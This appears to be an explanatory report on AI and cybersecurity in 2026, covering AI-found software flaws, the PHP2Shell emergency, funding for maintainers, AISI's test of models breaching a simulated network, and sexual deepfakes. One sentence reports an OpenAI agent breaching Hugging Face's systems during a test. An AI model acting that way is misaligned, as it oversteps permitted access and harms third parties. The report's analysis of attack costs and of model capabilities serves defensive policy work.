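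Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it was giving away its own product. They paid mainly for finding flaws, which was no longer the hardest part of the work.

Most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures up to 22 May for each stage of the work.

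| Flaws in open-source projects that the model or a reviewer rated high or critical | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real, and high or critical on review | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but reviewers agreed that the flaw was serious in only 62% of the cases they checked. If the same share holds for the unchecked cases, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, or almost four per project. Maintainers took two weeks on average to repair one, so a project with four would need about two months if its maintainers repaired them one at a time.

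Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to figures from its public dashboard, reproduced on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculated a repair rate of about 6% for the reported flaws and less than 1% for everything the programme had found. The 6% dates from early in the 90-day period, so it understates how many flaws maintainers would eventually repair. The figure of less than 1% is misleading because it counts only repairs to open-source projects, while the total includes flaws in the partners' own products. Anthropic did not publish a count of repairs to those products.

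Companies that fixed their own code moved faster. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Business customers used another of Anthropic's models to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code directly, whereas open-source repairs usually have to go through volunteers.

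### Whether the restricted model made the difference

Anthropic sells the model, so outside assessments matter. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had in an earlier version with an older model, but Anthropic does not say whether the two searches involved the same effort, so the comparison does not settle the question.

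If Epoch AI is right, restricting the model did more to delay attacks on flaws that people already knew about or could find by other means than to keep flaws hidden. The delay mainly helped people who had not yet updated their software. Epoch AI's view also implies that defenders outside the programme could have found many of the same flaws with models on general sale, as Anthropic acknowledges. Those defenders lacked people to check the results and write the repairs.

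### The work that falls on maintainers

Anthropic says several maintainers were badly short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor reports that other people had written with AI. Anthropic therefore had its own staff or one of six outside security firms check flaws before reporting them, unless maintainers asked to receive them unchecked. It sent about 70% of the flaws it reported (1,129 of 1,596) unchecked at maintainers' request.

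The programming language PHP runs up to 70% of websites. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) counts 15 confirmed flaws published between 1 July and mid-October. In the same period, the team closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not describe a security flaw or could not be reproduced, about seven for every flaw published. Ruling out a false report of a crash takes as long as confirming a real one.

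The PHP Foundation, the charity that supports the language, had one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors in October 2026, according to Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). The project was receiving nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year earlier, but the number of contributors had not doubled. The foundation's director, Elizabeth Barron, said AI had also made programmers more efficient. The security team uses a restricted OpenAI model to test reports and group those with the same cause, but a person still makes every decision.

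Rewards for reporting flaws can make the problem worse. Suppose a project pays $500 for each real flaw. When a report took a day to prepare, few people sent one unless they thought it was right. If a model can write a report for $2 and the report has a 1% chance of being right, the sender makes an average profit of $3. On average, a hundred such reports earn their senders $300 and identify one real flaw. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend 100 hours checking them.

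The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying for reports of security flaws at the end of January 2026. The lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that fewer than one report in 20 had proved genuine since the start of 2025. Ending the payments removes the motive for careless reports, but also a reason for skilled researchers to look for flaws.

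Paying for repairs may be a better use of the money. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme sends projects proposed fixes as well as reports of flaws. By August 2026 it had reported 2,036 possible flaws in 70 projects, according to Trail of Bits, a security firm that takes part. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them (23%) and had yet to decide on fixes for another 213. These figures suggest that maintainers get through more flaws when someone else drafts the repair. They do not prove that OpenAI's approach works better than Anthropic's, because they come from later in the year and cover different projects.

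### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026 PHP's maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws, which became known as PHP2Shell. Either could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts that a developer noticed the weakness behind the first flaw while repairing a problem found by an outside audit in 2024. The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body, had paid for the audit. Nobody knew how to exploit the weakness, and each possible repair had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so work stalled repeatedly. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the decision process and a lack of resources. More money might therefore have helped,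 but would not have been enough on its own.

Proof that an attack was possible ended the stalemate. The security firm Calif reported such proof on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same weakness that day. Google's security company Wiz followed later that month. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had funded Calif's audit through Patch the Planet, and that Calif used only generally available models. Calif said its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. This fits Epoch AI's assessment, because maintainers had suspected the weakness since 2024 but lacked evidence that someone could exploit it.

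Several people then worked on the repair full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. The release came 71 days after Calif's report, which used up most of the 90 days that finders usually allow before publishing a flaw. A project with only volunteers could easily miss that deadline, and the finder may then publish the flaw while every user is still exposed.

*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the maintainers planned to give the fix to the largest web hosts before anyone else. A host that runs millions of websites can update them all, so giving the fix to a few hosts early greatly reduces the number of sites that get it late. But on 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online, and the maintainers moved the release forward by a day. Ondřej Surý, a volunteer, prepared the installable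 packages, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

One supplier, Chainguard, had already sent the fixes to its customers. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified breaking the agreed date. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up. If Lorenc was right, waiting would have left his customers exposed to a real attack. If not, Chainguard protected them a little sooner and increased the risk to everyone who did not yet have a fix.

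### Who bore the cost of the race

British and European cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline, and government websites across Europe went down. The public could not use those sites because of a flaw in software it had not chosen. Website operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Thousands of organisations each had to do this work, although the maintainers had written the repair only once.

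Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release, and mass activity began shortly after the release, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but that count does not show how many succeeded. Barron said the foundation had no evidence that anyone had succeeded before the flaws became public. In late October the security commentator Sanabria knew of successful attacks only on decoy servers, which researchers leave exposed to study criminals.

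Sanabria attributed this to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit and the attack programs available online did not work. Two firms, Calif and Trail of Bits, had working programs but did not release them. In the table of hypothetical websites, every late updater suffers a break-in, but in this case few or none did in the first weeks. That could change if a criminal or a better model produces a working attack program.

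Opinions differ on how well the response worked. *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (TechTarget, 2026) emphasises the leak and the shutdowns. Whittaker thinks coordination probably prevented many break-ins, because the secret largely held for more than two months. In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted. The lack of known breaches does not settle this, because it could mean that the danger was small or that the shutdowns and rapid updates worked.

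### Reducing the number of late updaters

Many people update late because updating is hard for them, not because they are careless. According to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, the maintainers no longer issue official fixes for PHP 8.1 and older versions. Anyone running those versions has to upgrade, which may break their website, or find another supplier of fixes. PHP also runs inside routers, storage devices and office equipment, whose owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer. Sanabria considers those devices a low risk as long as strangers cannot reach them over the internet.

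Automatic updates spare users the effort of installing fixes. In July 2026 the makers of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, released fixes for a critical flaw and forced the update onto affected sites. This resembles the European rule on immobilisers because protection no longer depends on each owner taking action. But a faulty update would also reach everyone at once.

Where people have to arrange protection themselves, those who pay often get it sooner. Wordfence sells firewalls for WordPress sites. Its *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) explains that the company protected paying customers on the day WordPress released its fix, while users of the free version were due to get the same protection 30 days later. Those users could install the WordPress fix for free, so the delay mattered only for sites that had not updated, which are the sites that most need a firewall.

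More repairs also mean more updates to install. One release by the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual, and Microsoft expected its own releases to keep growing. Cautious organisations test an update before installing it, in case it breaks something they rely on. If the number of fixes grows fivefold but the number of testers does not, more systems will be updated late.

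### Who pays for shared repairs

AI developers have become important funders of this work. Anthropic gave PHP's maintainers access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI paid for the audit that led to the repair of a long-suspected flaw. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber defence programme for organisations with few resources. Both companies depend on open-source software and gain customers and goodwill by showing that their models help defenders.

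This support is voluntary, and much of it comes as access to models. The PHP Foundation pays its staff from donations and grants. In May it announced a grant from the open-source security fund Alpha-Omega for a new PHP security team (PHP Foundation, 2026). Barron still calls PHP "incredibly underfunded". Companies that earn money from PHP websites get the same repairs whether or not they donate. Making software sellers liable for insecure products might give some of them a reason to contribute, but the volunteers have no sales revenue to pay damages from.

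A levy on large commercial users would match costs to benefits better than donations do. If each of the 10,000 companies in the earlier example paid $5, together they would cover the $50,000 repair, and each would still gain $95. Determining who uses which component, and how much, would be difficult because many companies do not know what their own software contains.

### Proving that code lacks certain flaws

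A repair removes one flaw and leaves any others in place. Formal verification instead uses mathematical proof to show that a program cannot fail in a specified way, and a computer checks each step of the proof. Verification has rarely been affordable because it takes so much expert labour. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse. In some cases Claude first had to repair flaws that made a property false. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

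Such proofs could also help people who update late. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix, but if a library cannot fail in a given way, its maintainers will never have to publish a fix for that kind of flaw. Users still have to install the proved version, but they can do so before anyone knows of a flaw to exploit.

Each proof covers only the property and conditions that its author specified. For one library, used to write software for a type of computer chip, the proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of failure. How much risk the project removed depends on how many people use each library and which failures its proof rules out, so the number of libraries is a poor measure of it.

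The project is not directly comparable to seL4, whose verification covered a whole system in far more depth. But if proofs become cheap, a developer can pay once for a proof that protects every user, without asking maintainers to sort through thousands of reports. Whenever maintainers change the code, someone has to check the proof and repair it if it no longer holds. That work will fall on the same small teams unless a funder pays for it or AI does most of it.

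## Hospitals, utilities and small firms asked to raise their own defences

A fix to shared software protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it. Only the hospital can fix many other weaknesses, such as a former employee's account that is still open or a scanner its maker no longer supports. In August 2026 more than 100 technology, security and finance companies signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which urged every organisation to do more of this work. The security advisory firm IANS counted 116 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Visa and Mastercard, in *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026).

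The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. They argued that defenders had limited time to use the same AI to repair weaknesses that had built up over years.

### What the signatories asked of each group

| Group | Main requests | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation | Make cyber defence a leadership priority, fix the most dangerous weaknesses first, limit what each account can reach, replace outdated systems | None mentioned |
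| Security and technology companies | Test defences continuously, help essential services install tools and check repairs, share intelligence about attacks | None mentioned |
| Governments | Coordinate the response, widen access to defensive AI, make attackers pay a price | Pay for defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money |
| AI developers | Give defenders responsible access to models, train them, help them in person, share credible assessments of threats | Provide "significant funding" |

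The signatories give their most practical advice to potential victims. If a hospital limits each account to what its user needs, a criminal who steals a receptionist's password cannot open the pharmacy's records. If the hospital cannot update an old scanner without interrupting treatment, the signatories want it to protect the scanner another way, such as by disconnecting it from the internet. They also suggest using cheaper AI models for routine checks and keeping the most capable ones for the hardest problems.

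The requests to governments and AI developers mention funding but no amounts. The signatories set no deadlines or penalties for any group. The closest they come to a test of success is asking security companies to measure progress by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether repairs work.

An open letter is not binding, but customers and government bodies can already enforce some of the duties it gives to potential victims. A customer can insist on better security in a contract. After a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, government bodies sued it for failing to protect consumers' data, according to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, an analysis for the American think tank CSIS. By contrast, nobody can sue an AI developer for failing to provide "significant funding". In practice, the heaviest obligations therefore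 fall on the organisations under attack, whatever balance the signatories intended.

### Who signed and who has paid

IANS noted that the signatories committed no money in the letter. Wolfgang Goerlich, an IANS adviser, pointed out that no hospital or water utility had signed. Some energy companies did, but most signatories were companies that sell technology or can afford it.

Other critics doubted that poorer organisations most needed access to AI. Summer Craze Fowler, also at IANS, said the most capable models would not help organisations without staff who know how to use them. Such models can behave unpredictably and need strict controls, and she asked who would build those controls at a local water company. She proposed a corps of trained defenders instead of more open letters.

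John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills, told CPO Magazine for its article *OpenAI* that companies earning billions from security should provide some services free to towns that cannot pay. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to another security firm, saw a pattern in which "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution". He wanted public money to pay for basics first, such as backups and taking industrial controllers off the public internet.

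Jake Williams of IANS accused the AI developers of a conflict of interest. During a test in July, an OpenAI agent had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other developers had since admitted similar failures. Williams thought warnings about inevitable attacks distracted from these mistakes. His objection is a reason to distrust the developers' account of who is responsible, but it does not make the warnings false, and government agencies that sell no AI have issued similar ones.

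OpenAI answered part of the criticism on 3 September by launching Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, its $1 billion programme of subsidised access to its models. *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (Axios, 2026) lists water systems, electricity providers and local governments among the intended users. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the $1 billion as AI credits, while The Straits Times (2026), in *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, also mentions training and technical aid. Anthropic's earlier commitment of up to $100 million under Project Glasswing also consisted mostly of credits.

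If 10,000 organisations shared $1 billion equally, each would get $100,000. That would buy a lot of model use, but a water company cannot use model credits to pay a technician. Whether the programme helps the organisations Fowler had in mind therefore depends on how much of it pays for staff.

The programme does include some help from people. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre that helps thousands of American public bodies, including hospitals, schools and utilities, share warnings and respond to attacks. The pilot gives a first group of defenders training and hands-on help in checking which flaws are real and deciding which to repair first. OpenAI has not revealed how large that group is, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*, but says the pilot could eventually benefit the centre's wider membership. More than 35 products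 and services from partner companies also use OpenAI's cyber models, which should suit organisations that already pay a security supplier.

### Breaking into a hardened network for $168

Three months after the letter, the British institute AISI published evidence that the most capable models could do what the signatories feared. It tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that followed many standard defensive practices. Unlike in earlier tests, AISI planted no weak route for the models to find. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

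*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of $429 and 42.6 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do before in its simulated networks.

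Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated security controls, but no security team monitored it or responded. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they effectively started with a foothold, though they had no passwords. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI still calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be capable of more than this test required.

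The lack of a security team matters less for small organisations. A large bank has people who might notice an intruder at three in the morning, while a dental practice probably has nobody watching and may have weaker controls than Zero Energy's.

Criminals cannot simply repeat the test with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI released it with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. They could try to get past the safeguards or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. If the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI measured in mid-2026 still holds, such a model would arrive between about March and June 2027. But AISI cautioned that its measurement did not predict whether open-weight models would match closed models' sharp improvements since February.

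Cheaper attacks matter most to organisations that were not previously worth attacking. Suppose a small firm would pay a $10,000 ransom, and one attack in 20 ends in payment. Each attempt then brings in $500 on average. If a specialist charges $5,000 for the work, the attack loses money, but at $168 it makes an average profit of $332. The criminal still has to obtain a foothold in the firm's network and a model without safeguards, then collect the ransom. If these steps cost more than $332 per attempt, the firm is still not worth attacking.

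If basic precautions reduced the criminal's chance of payment to one in 100, an attempt would bring in only $100 on average and the attack would be unprofitable. But the median cost fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and another fall of that size, to about $66, would make the attack profitable again.

### Why defenders gain less from the same tools

Defenders can use capable models too, and the letter's signatories hope this will give defenders the advantage. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. Agentic defence means letting an AI system take protective action by itself, such as installing an update or blocking a connection, instead of only advising a person.

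Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker's program can detect when it has succeeded, because the break-in works or the planted software makes contact, so it can try one approach after another without supervision. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success. If nothing happens after an update, the update may have stopped an attack, or nobody may have tried one.

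Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker's program that makes 1,000 attempts and fails in 99% of them still breaks in ten times, and the failures do the attacker little harm. If a hospital's AI system makes 1,000 changes to the network and gets 99% of them right, any of the ten mistakes could lock doctors out of patients' records. Somebody has to weigh each risky change and take responsibility for the result, so the defence can work only as fast as staff can review the changes.

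Chismon says some board members would see a defensive mistake that disabled the company's systems much like an attack, except that they would have someone to blame. A manager who expects blame for a failed update but sympathy after an attack has reason to delay the update.

In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) recommended starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts. Under his framework, defenders decide which actions to automate by considering how many systems an action would reach, how much harm a mistake could do, how critical the systems are, how predictable the result is and whether staff could reverse it. Blocking one suspicious email would easily qualify for automation, but rewriting a hospital's firewall rules would not.

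After AISI's test, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. A hospital that installs updates this quickly has little time to check that they will not break equipment it needs for treatment. Disconnecting systems that do not need the internet is often safer, because it reduces the number of urgent updates.

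Small organisations also face a higher cost per employee. Keeping one person watching a network day and night takes about five full-time staff, allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs £50,000 a year, that comes to £50 per employee in an organisation of 5,000 people and £12,500 in one of 20. A shared service could spread the cost. Surnow suggests that AI companies, or outside firms they trust, could scan small firms' networks without giving those firms the model. The small firms would still have to act on the results, unless the service also made the repairs.

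### What attackers have used so far

Evidence from real attacks supports the critics who wanted to pay for basics first. In September, officials had not seen attacks increase to match the record number of software repairs. By late November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency said attackers' costs had fallen mainly because they could combine freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

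None of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, and an organisation with the staff and time could have repaired them without the most capable AI. Most of the AI models that broke into real systems during developers' tests over the summer also did so by simple means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months, because criminals could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). AISI's test suggests that repairing old weaknesses may eventually not be enough, since the Astra models found routes that nobody had planted. A water company with limited money still has good reason to repair the weaknesses criminals already use.

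### Whether attacks will shift to small and foreign firms

Surnow predicts that "the heaviest losses may fall to small and foreign firms". Criminals prefer wealthy companies because these can pay larger ransoms, but they can also afford the best security. Anthropic at first gave its restricted model to a few dozen organisations, and most of those it added later were also large. Surnow expects small firms to remain without access, or to lack the money and staff to use such models if they get it. She also cites a White House attempt to keep Anthropic's model from foreign firms. She therefore thinks attacks on rich targets may increase abroad, while small firms suffer most within the United States.

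The argument about access is partly out of date, because OpenAI's programme is meant for organisations with few resources and anyone with the equipment can run GLM-5.3. In September OpenAI offered the Ukrainian government access to Daybreak to help protect civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's incident response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospital systems and the energy sector. But an agreement with one government does little for a small manufacturer in Brazil, and organisations that get credits or a free model still need staff to use them.

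Even if access remains unequal, large firms may be the better targets. Suppose a large company would pay a $1 million ransom and a small one $10,000, and an attack on either has a 5% chance of success. An attempt is worth $50,000 against the large company and $500 against the small one. If better tools cut the large company's risk to 0.5%, an attempt against it is still worth $5,000, ten times as much as one against the small firm. Larger networks take more work to attack, but when a run costs a few hundred dollars, the extra work may cost less than the $4,500 difference.

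Small firms' share of attacks could also grow even if criminals don't switch targets. Suppose criminals break into 100 large firms and 100 small ones each month, and the large firms then get better tools. The table shows two possible results.

| | Large firms | Small firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Criminals move from large firms to small ones | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Attempts on everyone triple, and the new tools stop two-thirds of those on large firms | 100 | 300 | 400 |

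In both cases the share of break-ins at small firms rises from half to three-quarters. If criminals switched from large firms to small ones, the large firms' protection caused 50 extra break-ins at small firms. If attempts tripled everywhere, small firms would have suffered 300 break-ins anyway, and the large firms' tools prevented 200 break-ins without adding any at small firms. The first case requires that criminals' time limits how many attacks they can make, and automation makes that limit less important unless they still have to negotiate each ransom themselves.

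Surnow's prediction that attacks will shift to other targets is plausible but unproven, because she does not count victims by size before and after large companies gained access.

Researchers could test her prediction much as Ayres and Levitt studied LoJack, by using differences in when protection arrived. Anthropic's first partners, for example, got its restricted model two months before the second group. If criminals switch targets, attacks on small firms should have risen first in industries where the large companies had early access. Two months may be too short to show a clear effect, and many small firms never report attacks. Researchers would also need records of failed attempts, because they cannot tell from successful break-ins alone whether criminals changed targets or one group had better defences.

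### What the British government has offered

In April 2026, the UK Government asked AI companies to help build defences that could find and repair weaknesses in critical networks without human direction. It also promised £90 million over three years for cyber resilience. The announcement's summary describes the money as help for small and medium-sized businesses, but the details say only that the funding will include support for them. Even if all of it were split equally among a million small businesses, each would get £30 a year.

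The government also invited businesses to sign a voluntary Cyber Resilience Pledge. A company that signs must make security the board's responsibility, join the NCSC's free warning service, and require its suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security. Ministers wrote to more than 180 leading businesses to encourage them to sign.

The requirement on suppliers could do more for small firms' security than the letter's general appeal, because a supplier without the certificate may lose a customer. But while the large company signs voluntarily, its small suppliers have to pay for the certificate and do the work, and they bear the cost unless they can raise their prices. Large companies that share the cost would also protect themselves against break-ins through their suppliers.

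Financial firms face closer supervision. In May the finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority told them to plan for attacks that use the most capable AI models, as Muvija M and Abdulla (2026) reported in *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*. Unlike the letter's signatories, regulators can follow up by inspecting and penalising firms.

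The most ambitious British plan would take some of the work away from individual organisations. The NCSC wants to build Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. CPO Magazine reported that, after the announcement, the agency did not answer questions about when the blueprint would become a working system. Chismon has since acknowledged that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to rely on. The plan also leaves out most small firms, because they don't run government networks or critical infrastructure.

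Until it works, the NCSC expects organisations to invest more. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving them exposed. That criticism may be fair for a profitable company that put off replacing its computers, but most British hospitals depend on budgets that the government sets. They can replace old systems faster only if they get more public money or spend less on patients.

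## Sexual deepfakes of real people

Sexual deepfakes are realistic sexual images or videos of real people, made with AI and usually without consent. Individuals have no defence against them comparable to closing old accounts or disconnecting equipment from the internet, which even a hospital with little money can do. The maker needs only an ordinary photograph of the victim. Older software put the victim's face on an existing pornographic picture, while "nudify" tools keep the face and background of the photograph and replace the clothed body with a naked one.

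People faked sexual images of others in darkrooms and later with Photoshop, but this took skill and patience. AI has removed most of that barrier, and private individuals are now common targets. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) sampled 1,000 opening posts from a board for adult requests on the anonymous forum 4chan. In 86% of them, the poster asked other users to make a sexual fake. Posters often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The board is not a business, as *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) points out, so cutting off payments would not stop it.

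### What staying out of sight costs

One photograph is enough to make a sexual deepfake, so someone who deletes 199 of her 200 pictures gains very little. She would also have to persuade her friends, school and employer to delete theirs, and a classmate could still take a new one. Old pictures are a risk too. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, found sexualised images of herself made with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. One showed her at 14, according to the campaign article *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*.

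Hiding photographs also fails against the people most determined to cause harm. A man who wants to humiliate a former partner probably already has photographs of her. Someone who only wants a picture of an attractive stranger may give up on a woman whose photographs he cannot find, but he can easily choose another.

Not posting on the social network X might have protected some of Grok's victims, but it would also have kept them out of the conversation. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok on X were replies to other people's posts. A woman who posted nothing gave those users nothing to reply to. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, summarising earlier research, list silencing among the harms to victims, along with extortion, harassment and stalking. They do not estimate how many people withdraw or what they give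 up, and St. Clair's experience cannot show how common withdrawal is.

Politicians can hardly withdraw from public view. AI Forensics identified more than 350 public figures, a third of them politicians, in its sample of Grok's images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that in 2024 the American Sunlight Project found deepfakes of 26 members of Congress on pornographic sites, 25 of them women. If the prospect of such images persuades a woman not to run for office, her precaution also deprives voters of a candidate.

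### Software that protects photographs

Several research groups have built tools that add barely noticeable noise to a photograph before its owner publishes it. The noise is meant to disrupt an AI model's attempt to edit the picture. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) tested four of these tools on 648 synthetic pictures of clothed adults, so no real people appeared in the results. Their score runs from 0 (the edited picture is fully sexualised) to 1 (it is not sexualised at all).

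| Protection | Attacker edits exactly the area the tool expected | Attacker edits a slightly larger area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Only AdvPaint worked well, and only when its user had correctly guessed which part of the picture the attacker would edit. Its score fell to 0.28 when the edited area grew further. PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than no protection even when the guess was right. Three of the tools made the face harder for recognition software to match, but a classmate might still recognise it.

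Qiwei and colleagues used one older image model for all the attacks, so the exact scores may not apply to newer models. Even a perfect tool could not protect copies of a photograph that other people had already saved.

### Removing images after someone posts them

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this duty, says platforms must remove copies too, in advice reprinted in Hays Post's *FTC* (2026). If a platform does nothing for 48 hours, the victim can report it to the FTC, as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.

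The platform pays for removal, but the victim has to find the images and report them. If a fake appears on 20 websites and each report takes 15 minutes, the victim spends five hours on the first round of reports and then has to check whether each site complied. Anyone who saved the picture can post it again on another site. The victim also bears any harm done before removal, and a whole school can see a picture within 48 hours.

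Matching services reduce the repeated work of removing copies of the same image. StopNCII, a free service to which the FTC refers victims, creates a digital fingerprint of an image on the victim's own device. Participating platforms compare uploads with the fingerprint and can block copies without receiving the original from the victim. People can register a real intimate photograph before anyone leaks it, but they cannot register a deepfake before it exists, and a fingerprint of one fake will not catch a newly generated one. AI Forensics notes that X was already using StopNCII's fingerprints when Grok began producing sexualised images in large numbers.

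Britain has put more of the burden on offenders and platforms. Creating a sexual deepfake without consent became a crime there on 6 February 2026, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In September the communications regulator Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Bans on nudify tools

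If a ban on the tool works, victims don't have to do anything to protect themselves. On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to prohibit AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Faisal (2026) explains in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* that the ban covers both supplying and using such systems. Companies that offer AI systems must include adequate safeguards against making this material, according to Kitson (2026) in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

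The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which is a serious threat to a small industry. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimated that the whole trade was worth up to $36 million a year. But regulators still have to find the operators and collect the money.

On the day the EU ban began, nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still online, and the tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have closed, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to test enforcement, and the official guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026)). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, just over six million of them from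 the EU. An operator outside Europe could therefore block all EU visitors and keep about five-sixths of its traffic.

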